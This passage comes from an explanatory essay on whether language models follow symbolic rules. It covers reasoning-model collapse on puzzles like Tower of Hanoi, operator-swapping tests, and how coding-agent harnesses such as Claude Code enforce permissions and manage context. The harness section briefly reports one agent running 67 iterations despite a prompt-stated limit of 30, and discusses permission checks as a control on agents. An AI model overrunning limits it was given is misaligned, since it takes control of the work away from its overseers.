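3. Move the other n − 1 disks on top of it, again using this procedure.

If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The procedure stays the same as the number of disks grows, but carrying it out takes much longer.

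### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once such puzzles are large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles and set the difficulty of each by its size:

- Tower of Hanoi, with more or fewer disks.
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers on a line have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over one another. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
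- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, with more or fewer blocks.

Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and the first two also had versions that answered without long reasoning.

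The versions without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it was usually far below its length limit.

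The number of moves alone does not explain how hard each puzzle was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and typically made its first mistake by about the fourth move.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution procedure in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence for this because the procedure determines every move. The Checker Jumping procedure tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search.

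### The dispute over the collapse

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a widely shared reply written mostly by Claude Opus, came out the same month. It raised three main objections.

One objection was that the models had lost marks on River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, it is impossible to get everyone across. The objection was correct, and Apple's revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The correction makes little difference to the result, because most models had already failed at three pairs.

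Lawsen also argued that the models reached their limits on answer length. At about 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves for n disks takes roughly 10(2ⁿ − 1) tokens, or about 41,000 for 12 disks. Claude and R1 could write 64,000, so the limit does not explain failures at eight or nine disks. Lawsen suggested that models stop early anyway, and cited one that wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer short. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move usually comes long before the end, around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. This answers Lawsen's objection well, because stopping early would not make any of the listed moves illegal.

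The third objection was that the models knew the solution. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. Shojaee and colleagues answered that tools would hide the ability they wanted to measure, much as software would in an exam on doing integrals by hand. Together with Apple's results, Lawsen's test is evidence that the models knew the procedure but could not reliably carry it out at length.

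In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the replies to Apple "weak sauce" and points out that Lawsen's was written as a joke and contained errors. Lawsen's reply was still right about River Crossing.

### Small errors in long solutions

A sudden drop in accuracy need not mean that a model has stopped following the procedure. If it gets each move right with probability q, independently of the others, it solves a puzzle with n disks with probability

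q^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks | 7 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A model that gets 99 percent of moves right will therefore solve most five-disk puzzles but almost no ten-disk ones, even though it works the same way on both.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests an explanation of this kind. Models had to write the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly shuffled disk labels, so a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curve matched a formula in which small errors add up. The carrying mistakes that Bie and colleagues found in long additions mostly followed a similar formula.

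This explanation also accounts for why supplying the procedure did not help, since the model would already have had it. Shojaee and colleagues object that R1 still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. But a network can also give its highest score to a wrong move, so removing the randomness does not prevent every error.

Two of Apple's results are harder to explain by a small, fixed error rate per move. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got through more than 100 moves with ten. A fixed error rate per move would not depend on the number of disks, though some variation is due to chance. The models also failed at River Crossing puzzles that take only 11 moves, which is too few for small errors to explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen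 few larger versions of that puzzle in training because they are rare on the web. Lawsen points out that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, because a simple rule gives the next move in Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require choosing among alternatives. If so, the models may have failed at River Crossing more because they couldn't find a plan than because they couldn't follow one.

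### Newer models

The models in Apple's study are now well out of date. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, and nine puzzles. It still reports a sharp collapse in performance on Tower of Hanoi once the solution is longer than a model can keep track of.

More recent models can keep track for much longer. The three best models in Lee's room-swapping test each got all five of the 1,000-swap documents right without running code. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of an uncorrected error at each swap would get through all 5,000 swaps less than 1 percent of the time, so these models' error rates are probably lower. Each document has about as many steps as a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Lee's documents state each swap, whereas in Tower of Hanoi the model has to work out each move, but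 the rule is simple. The best current models would therefore probably solve ten-disk puzzles far more often than those of early 2025. Other 2026 models did badly on Lee's test.

### A robot with a symbolic planner

Neurosymbolic systems can avoid planning errors by leaving the planning to a symbolic program. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared one such system with a purely learned one on Tower of Hanoi, using a simulated robot arm and blocks in place of disks. The learned system was π0, a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements). One version of π0 received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", and another received one command at a time from an optimal plan.

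The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking blocks that people had labeled. From these it derived a set of symbolic actions, each with conditions and effects. A conventional planner used the actions to find a sequence of moves, and small networks located the blocks and controlled the arm. Duggan and colleagues trained the π0 versions on 300 examples, half of them complete games with three blocks.

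| | Neurosymbolic | π0, one instruction | π0, given the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

Planning does not seem to have been π0's main problem with three blocks. The version given the optimal plan never finished the puzzle, and Duggan and colleagues attribute most failures to imprecise movements, such as missed grasps. The puzzle takes seven moves, and a robot that succeeds at each with probability 0.87 would finish about 38 percent of the time, close to the 34 percent they observed. The match is rough because failures clustered near the start. Much of the neurosymbolic system's advantage may therefore come from better control of the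 arm.

The four-block puzzle gives better evidence about rule-following. The first block should go to the middle platform, but both versions of π0 tended to carry it to the right, as in the three-block game. One version had never seen a four-block game, and the other did not follow the correct command it was given. The symbolic planner avoided this mistake because it worked out a new plan from the same actions.

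The study shows that a system built for stacking blocks can learn its rules from few examples, apply them to a larger puzzle and use much less energy than a large network adapted to the same task. It cannot show that general-purpose AI should work this way, because π0 can learn many other tasks, while the neurosymbolic system's designers chose its parts for problems that break down into a few kinds of action. Marcus, who thinks the result vindicates Apple's paper, agrees that the system is purpose-built and says he would prefer one that could work out what each situation requires.

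The comparison also provides little evidence about reasoning models, since π0 does not write out its reasoning. Duggan and colleagues separately asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to plan from pictures of the starting position and the goal. It produced an optimal plan in 84 percent of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest, while two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. Some of GPT-5's errors may have come from misreading the pictures.

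### Rules that conflict with training

A model that has seen millions of additions can answer 5 + 2 correctly without following any rule it has been given. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow the rules they are given by changing those rules. They gave each model a program in a small C-like language and formal rules for what every symbol does, then asked for the final values of the variables.

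In one version, familiar operators traded meanings. The sign "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition, so "x = 5 + 2" set x to 3. Multiplication traded places with division, and "less than" with "greater than". In another version, symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the usual operators, so a model could learn what they did only from the rules. An interpreter with the right set of rules would run all the versions equally well. On short programs written by people, with the rules in one of two notations, the models gave the correct values this often:

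| | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, writing out steps | 78% | 38% | 2% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

Most models did worse with swapped meanings than with unfamiliar symbols, so what they had learned about "+" interfered with the rule they were given. Misunderstanding the notation is an unlikely explanation, because nearly all of them could match individual rules to English descriptions. But the notation did affect how well some models applied the rules. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, scored 71 percent on swapped meanings with one notation and 7 percent with the other.

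Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped rules almost perfectly, which is evidence against the idea that language models in general can't do this. But it did worse on longer, more complex programs. On machine-generated programs, typically almost 800 lines long, its accuracy was 69 percent with the usual meanings and 26 percent with the swapped ones.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) made the task easier by asking only whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule any error broke. The open coding models tested still relied on what they had learned in training and did especially badly when the rules had changed. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026, so it is uncertain how much of the problem remains in them.

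### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the set is harder for AI than everyday questions.

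The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, they averaged 86 percent. This stricter score is the chance of getting 16 correct answers in a row, four to each question in a group. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. Six correct answers give 1, and five give 5/15, or one third. A single mistake in the 24 answers to a group therefore cuts its score from 100 to 33 percent.

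A model that was right 97 percent of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The actual average is much higher because the mistakes are concentrated on certain questions, many of which involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues used another model to classify the mistakes and attributed about 73 percent of them to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects.

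The 86 percent figure therefore understates how well these models follow rules. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, which include sorting lists, editing strings and manipulating symbols, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 percent on the strict measure, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models scored 97.5 percent.

In some models, much of this reliability comes from written reasoning. At a low-effort setting, one of those two, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on these questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision. The other, Gemini 4 Neon, did about as well overall at low effort, perhaps because it still wrote nearly 800 tokens of reasoning per answer, compared with Carbon's 29.

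Some of the remaining mistakes resemble those in the earlier tests. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, a model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for instance by giving the standard solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Smaller models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer, which a program that printed the result of its calculation would not do.

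### Whether people do better

People make mistakes on these questions too. Kelly and colleagues gave each original question, but not its variants, to four people, who could use pen and paper but no calculator. The researchers kept only the questions that at least three of the four answered correctly, and even on those, people were right 90.8 percent of the time. One candidate question asked for a list of the capital letters in a sentence, and three of the four people left out or added a letter.

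People and models also had opposite strengths. Across all the candidate questions, people did best on vision, at 84 percent, and worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions, at 76 percent. The models did best on the mathematical and algorithmic questions and worst on vision. So the best current models are probably more dependable than a person without tools on simple symbolic tasks.

An occasional mistake is therefore weak evidence against symbolic processing. Someone who slips in a long multiplication may still know the method, and a program on a computer with faulty memory would also give some wrong answers. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. If a system applies a rule but sometimes slips, its accuracy should fall as the number of steps grows, and the choice of symbols should matter little. The mistakes in Tower of Hanoi mostly fit this pattern. QwQ's drop from 98 to 7 percent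 when the meanings of operators were swapped does not fit, because it is far too large for occasional slips to explain.

People would presumably also make some mistakes with swapped operators, but Thimmaiah and colleagues did not test this. If people showed a smaller version of the same effect, that would fit Smolensky's view that symbolic rules describe both minds and networks only approximately. It would be harder to reconcile with Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, unless the mistakes came from something other than the rules, such as limited attention.

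Long runs of correct steps also don't prove that a network has learned a general rule. It could follow thousands of room swaps after learning only what each swap does, as with the ball under five cups, without a rule that works for any number of rooms. Changing the symbols or the rules is a better test, but most published tests of this kind involve older or weaker models.

Kambhampati's argument depends more on how often the errors occur than on what causes them. A model that got each move right 99.9 percent of the time would still fail almost two thirds of ten-disk puzzles, and an exact checker would catch every failure.

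## What the harness adds to the model

A checker can catch a model's mistakes only if another program runs the checker and returns the result to the model. In a coding agent, the harness does this. It also controls what input the model receives, which commands may run and when the work stops. Marcus counts all this code as evidence that such agents are neurosymbolic. The strength of that evidence depends on what the code determines and how much worse the model performs with less of that code.

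### One task from start to finish

Anthropic explains the loop inside its coding agent Claude Code with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, follow a nearly identical request through the program's source code. The first pass through the loop goes like this:

| Step | What happens | What makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The harness combines its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request | Code |
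| Model output | The model writes a tool call to run the tests | Model |
| Parsing | The harness finds the tool's name and arguments in the output | Code |
| Permission check | The harness compares the call with its rules | Code, though it may ask the user or a neural classifier |
| Execution | The tests run, and three fail | Code |
| Result | The harness adds the test report to the conversation | Code |
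| Trimming | If the conversation is too long, the harness shortens it | Code decides when, and the model may write a summary |
| Stop test | The model's output contained a tool call, so the loop continues | Code applies the test, but the model chose to make the call |

In the second pass, the model calls tools to read auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all of them pass. It then writes a one-sentence report, and the loop ends because the response contains no tool call. The model made every choice that required understanding the bug. The harness could still have stopped the loop early if the user had limited the number of passes or the money spent.

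Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the loop that Claude Code shares with OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and several other agents. In simplified form:

1. state ← instructions + tool descriptions + request
2. state ← shorten(state), if it is too long
3. (R, T) ← model(state)
4. state ← state + R + the results of running T
5. If T is empty, show R to the user. Otherwise go back to step 2.

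Here R is the model's text and T is the set of tool calls in that text. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a research agent whose complete loop takes 18 lines of code.

### Rules the model cannot override

The permission check is the part of Claude Code that most resembles an expert system. Its rules apply to the form of a tool call, so a rule can, for example, allow every shell command that begins with "npm", the program that runs the tests. When several rules match the same call, a rule that denies it overrides one that asks the user, which overrides one that allows it. A denial applies even if the rule that allows the call is more specific. In Pinker and Prince's account of the past tense, by contrast, the specific entry "went" blocks the general rule. Putting denials first makes sense for a safety system, because wrongly running a command can do more damage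 than wrongly refusing one.

The model only writes text, so it cannot argue its way around these rules. That matters because people are not a dependable check. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93 percent of permission requests.

Rules in a prompt are weaker than rules enforced by the harness. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two systems in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. One system enforced its limits in the harness and kept to them. The other, which used Claude Code, stated its limits only in the prompt, and one agent ran for 67 iterations despite a limit of 30. The systems differed in other ways, but a counter in the code would have prevented that failure.

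Some harness code makes up for the network's imprecision. Ronacher, a software developer, found that Claude Code repairs faulty tool calls, for instance by accepting a wrong parameter name, converting a value to the right type or dropping fields the tool does not have. Ronacher suggests that training inside such a harness does little to teach a model to write exact calls, because the model is still rewarded when the harness fixes its errors.

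Developers appear to be relying more on exact rules. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven harnesses and compared eight of them in April and July 2026. Over those three months, developers moved rules about the agents' behaviour out of the prompt and into configuration settings. This is a shift towards symbolic methods, but it affects how people control a model more than how the model solves problems.

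They also found that the eleven harnesses search codebases with exact text search and programs that parse code. None compares vectors, although researchers have long used that method to find related passages of text. When an agent renames a function, exact search finds every place where the name appears, whereas a vector search finds passages that seem related and may miss some of those places.

### Shortening the conversation

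When a conversation outgrows the model's context, the harness has to leave something out. Claude Code tries up to five methods, starting with those that take little compute, such as shortening very long tool outputs. It has the model write a summary only if the conversation is still too long. Codex uses only the model's summary. The summary replaces the conversation in later passes, so anything it omits is lost to the model, even if the harness keeps a full record on disk. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of thirteen open-source coding agents, found that only Gemini CLI checks its own summaries.

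Harnesses could avoid permanently losing information by summarising the full record again before every call, but this is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would take about 26 minutes and cost $13.

They also compared a model's summary with an exact method. They gave Anthropic's summarising service 15,000 items and told it that every later question would ask whether a given item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were close to random guessing, and a control experiment showed that the summary had lost the information.

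A Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970, did much better in the same amount of space. It starts as a row of m bits, all set to 0. For each item, k fixed formulas each pick a position in the row, and the filter sets those bits to 1. To look up an item, it checks whether all k of its bits are 1. It never misses an item that is on the list, but sometimes accepts one that is not. With n items on the list, this happens with probability of about

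(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With ten bits per item and seven formulas, that is about 0.8 percent.

The test suits the Bloom filter because it only requires checking whether an item is on a list. A coding agent may also need to remember why it rejected an earlier fix, and no simple formula can extract that from a conversation. The result supports storing exact information in files or databases, but it doesn't justify giving up summaries written by models.

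### The comparison with Soar

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, also runs a loop over a memory full of symbols. In each cycle:

1. Every rule whose conditions match the memory fires. Some rules propose possible actions, called operators, and others state preferences among them.
2. A fixed procedure compares the preferences and selects one operator.
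3. Further rules carry out the operator, which changes the memory, and the cycle starts again.

To fix a failing test, Soar would need a rule such as "IF the goal is to fix a test AND memory holds no test report, THEN propose running the tests". It would need other rules for reading files, diagnosing faults and choosing among repairs. In Claude Code, the conversation serves as the memory, the harness repeats the cycle, and one call to the model replaces the matching, proposing and comparing. The prompt may contain advice about when to run tests, but the model determines whether that advice is followed.

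The two also differ when the next step is unclear. If Soar's preferences do not select a single operator, Soar detects an impasse and sets a subgoal to resolve it. After resolving it, Soar can store the result as a new rule. A language model always produces a next token, however uncertain the prediction, so the harness gets no equivalent signal. The model may write that it is stuck, but it may also continue with a bad plan.

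*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares language models to production systems. A production rule can rewrite one string of symbols as another. Given a string X, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation Y, so it behaves like an enormous collection of rules of the form X → XY, each with a probability. The paper therefore describes language agents in terms taken from systems like Soar. An agent has a working memory and long-term memories for events, facts and skills. It repeatedly proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. Its skills are partly in the harness's code and partly in the model's weights.

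This is a useful way to organise the parts of an agent, but it does not show that the model is symbolic, because a rule with a variable treats every value alike, while a model can assign quite different probabilities to two strings of the same form. An agent can also copy Soar's structure without any written rules for choosing actions. In Triframe, a harness that the evaluation organisation METR uses, some calls to a language model propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the harness carries out the highest-rated one.

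### The leak of Claude Code

Much of what outsiders know about Claude Code comes from source code that Anthropic released by accident. On 30 March 2026, the company published version 2.1.88 with a source map, a file that links the compressed code users receive to the original. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code*, Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed the file and recovered over 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the version, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) quotes the company as blaming human error in packaging the release.

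Some of the code was symbolic in a very simple way. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that Claude Code appears to scan prompts for signs of frustration. It does this with a text pattern that matches swear words and a few other words, such as "horrible".

Marcus focused on print.ts, which he describes as a 3,167-line "kernel" at the centre of Claude Code. He says the file is largely one big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a loop that symbolic AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Herbert Simon would have recognised. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

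The figures come from a programmer in a Hacker News discussion that the user treexs started. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, the article that Marcus links to, repeats them. Both treat the code as an example of bad engineering, and the programmer thought it should be at least eight separate modules. The 3,167 lines are a single function inside a longer file. According to the programmer, the function handles:

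- interruptions by the user and recovery from interrupted turns
- rate limits, which cap how often a program can call a service
- signing in to Amazon's cloud service
- installing and updating plugins
- switching between models
- the agent's run loop.

Only the last of these fits Marcus's description of a kernel, and the function does not seem to contain the main loop. It is called runHeadlessStreaming, and "headless" means nobody is using the program interactively. According to Anthropic's documentation, the "print" option starts Claude Code in this mode, for example so that another program can call it. Liu and colleagues found that every way of using Claude Code, headless or not, relies on the same loop in a different file, query.ts. The run loop in print.ts therefore probably passes messages to the shared loop.

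The loop in query.ts is also long, at 1,421 lines by the count in Guo's *Claude Code Deep Dive Part 2*. The model supplies the text and the tool calls, while the loop shortens the conversation, tracks spending, checks permissions, runs tools and recovers from errors. For example, if the service rejects a prompt as too long, the code shortens it and tries again, but only once per turn to avoid an endless loop.

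A branch point is a place where a program can continue in more than one way. A check that a user has signed in counts as much as a choice about how to repair a bug would, so 486 branch points are evidence that the program is complicated, but not that it reasons. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1.6 percent of the code is AI decision logic. That figure is rough and doesn't settle the question either, because the model's weights are not lines of code and a short program can be essential.

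Marcus is right that a symbolic program runs the loop and that Claude Code could not work without one. But print.ts is weak evidence that symbolic methods explain how well the agent solves problems. The tools that the model calls are better evidence for his view. Running the tests shows exactly whether a repair passes them, and a text search finds every use of a name.

### METR's comparison

If Claude Code's ability came from its extra code, the same model should do much worse in a simple loop. METR reported a test of this in February 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. One of METR's usual harnesses, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5.

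METR used a bootstrap to test whether the differences between harnesses could be due to chance. It repeatedly drew a random sample of the results, allowing repeats, and calculated each harness's time horizon from that sample. If two harnesses are equally good, each should have the longer time horizon in about half the samples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

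The test covers only two models. GPT-5-Codex, a specialised version of GPT-5, might do much better in Codex than the ordinary GPT-5 did, though METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. METR's tasks also run without human help, whereas people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work for a user who did not exist. Raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

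The result counts against Marcus's claim about print.ts, because ReAct did as well without that code. But METR's harnesses also let a model act on a computer, so the comparison shows only that a more elaborate harness did not help much more than a simple one, and it is not evidence against symbolic tools.

### Harnesses and the cost of an answer

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several tests. For most tests, the leaderboard compares a harness built for that test with one general-purpose harness. In the strongest cases, the specialised harness reached the same accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that prices for a fixed level of performance normally fall about tenfold a year, so this saving equals two years of progress.

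They also asked whether models or harnesses explain more of the differences in performance at a given price. They first converted each accuracy p to

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives more weight to improvements near 100 percent. Going from 94 to 95 percent adds 0.19, while going from 50 to 51 adds 0.04. A prediction based on the cost and the test alone explained about 52 percent of the variance in the result. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding that of the model.

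The comparison depends heavily on which harnesses, tests and models it includes. Developers made most of these harnesses for a single test, so they may not work as well elsewhere, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the tests. The share that models explain would also fall if the 18 models were more alike. On GAIA, a test of general tasks such as finding information and reading files, the specialised harness helped some models and hurt others.

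Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems in either of two harnesses, but one harness costs $1 per problem and the other $100. METR would find no difference, because it gives models a generous supply of tokens and scores what they complete. Gundlach and colleagues would find a hundredfold difference in cost. METR also compared good general-purpose harnesses with each other, while most of Gundlach and colleagues' data concern specialised ones.

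Neither study isolates the symbolic part of a harness. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the general-purpose harness already makes the model take every action by writing Python, so the specialised harnesses' gains over it do not come from adding code to a system that had none. A specialised harness may perform better because of a better prompt, fewer calls to the model or a more suitable tool, and the researchers say they cannot separate these causes with their data.

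They also noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on a test of reproducing published research. They speculate that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the program to suit the model. If so, part of the harness's benefit would come from learning and could not be credited to the code alone. This also complicates Raschka's claim in *Components of A Coding Agent* that the surrounding system matters as much as the model in many applications.

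### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1 percent.

The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, shows how much a task-specific harness can distort a score. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a special harness and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. A harness can thus make up for what a model lacks in one game without helping in another, much as Sutton would expect of knowledge that people build in by hand.

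By November, models had improved greatly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first to score 100 percent, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted that month by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. He also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, so Astra ranks above Fable only if its score on the adapted setup counts.

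The 30-point difference between Astra's scores doesn't show how much symbolic processing was involved. An adapted setup might preserve a model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next, or store a summary of what it has tried. These changes give the network better information, but it still has to work out the rules of the game. A setup might instead let the model write a program that simulates the game and searches for a winning sequence of moves. The program would then solve part of the problem by applying exact rules. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Improvements in the models better explain the rise from under 1 to over 70 percent on the standard setup.

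### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Brown expects stronger models to make many harnesses unnecessary, which implies that the choice of harness should matter less for them. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this prediction on five models. The study used three harnesses:

- ReAct's simple loop.
- A planner that divides up the task, an actor that carries out the parts and a rater that reviews the work.
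- A planner that writes a complete plan, which a fresh call to the model then carries out.

On GAIA's easier questions, the prediction held for Anthropic's models once Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. The strongest, Opus 4.7, scored only 3 percentage points higher in its best harness than in its worst, while the weakest, Haiku 4.5, had the largest gap. But on the harder questions, Opus 4.7's gap was 28 points, the largest in the study. GPT-5.5's gap on those questions was only 6 points, so the effect depended on model family as well as model strength.

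Little of this gap can come from symbolic methods, because the planner, actor and rater are all the same language model with different prompts. Differences in tools may explain some of it, since the simple loop had a web browser and the other two harnesses had a search tool. Starace ran the models with their reasoning switched off to save money. A model that plans in its chain of thought may gain less from a separate planner, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

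Minimal harnesses are the best evidence that elaborate ones are often unnecessary. Mini-SWE-agent, from researchers at Princeton and Stanford, has a loop of about 100 lines and a single tool, a command line. In developers' own figures from spring 2026, it scored 74 percent or more on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software faults. The figures for larger systems were 77.6 percent for OpenHands, 72.7 for Claude Code and 69.1 for Codex, which has about 1.1 million lines of code. Barbaste and colleagues warn that these results can't be used to rank the harnesses because they involve different models and dates. The results do show that a very small harness can score in the same range as much larger ones.

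Harnesses seem to have mattered more on this test a few years ago. Starace cites a comparison in which the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent with little effort to improve its performance and 62.2 percent with a lot. But nobody ran the same two harnesses with both older and newer models, so the apparent decline in their importance may reflect better simple harnesses as well as better models. Gundlach and colleagues had no data over time either, and they expect harnesses to remain as important or become more so.

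Most of the code in large harnesses serves purposes other than raising benchmark scores. In OpenCode, another coding agent, about three fifths of the code runs the terminal, web and desktop interfaces and the software development kit for outside developers. Other code handles security, cost and error recovery, which matter to users but hardly affect benchmark scores. Harnesses still need this code when the model improves.

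Mini-SWE-agent has only 100 lines of code, but it gives the model access to a computer's full set of symbolic tools through the command line. The model can search files exactly, run tests and execute any program it writes. Mini-SWE-agent's success is evidence that a strong model needs little help choosing what to do, but it doesn't show that the model could do the same work without those tools. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment that also started from a harness with only a command line and then improved it automatically. The gains came from better tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools, while changing the system prompt alone did not help.

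## Programs written by models

A coding agent that has only a command line does nearly all its work by writing commands and programs, which an ordinary interpreter then runs exactly as written. Neither side of the 1980s debate between symbolic and subsymbolic AI had in mind a system in which a neural network writes explicit rules.

### One word problem

A school buys 38 boxes of 144 pencils at $9 a box, then gives 27 pencils to each of 163 pupils. How many pencils are left? A language model can answer by writing a short program:

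bought = 38 * 144

given = 163 * 27

left = bought - given

The Python interpreter calculates that 1,071 are left. The network chose how to represent the problem, including which quantities matter, what to call them and how they relate. It left out the price because the answer doesn't depend on it.

Two groups of researchers introduced this method in 2022, one calling it PAL (program-aided language models) and the other Program of Thoughts. The PAL group replaced the numbers in a standard set of word problems with much larger ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's Codex model fell from about 66 percent to below 25 percent when it reasoned in words, but only from 72 to about 61 percent when it wrote programs. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder for a network, but they don't change the form of the program it has to write.

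Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, a symbolic program from 1964, solved word problems by turning English sentences into equations. It used patterns that Bobrow wrote by hand, and it failed on sentences that matched none of them. A language model replaces those patterns and leaves the exact calculation to a conventional program.

Fu, Wei and colleagues survey systems of this kind in *Code as Agent Harness* (2026). They describe three uses of code: to reason, as in the pencil problem; to act, as when a program controls a robot or a website; and to represent an environment, as in a simulator. They also distinguish the harness that developers build from the code that an agent writes, runs and revises during a task, and they consider the agent's code relatively underexplored.

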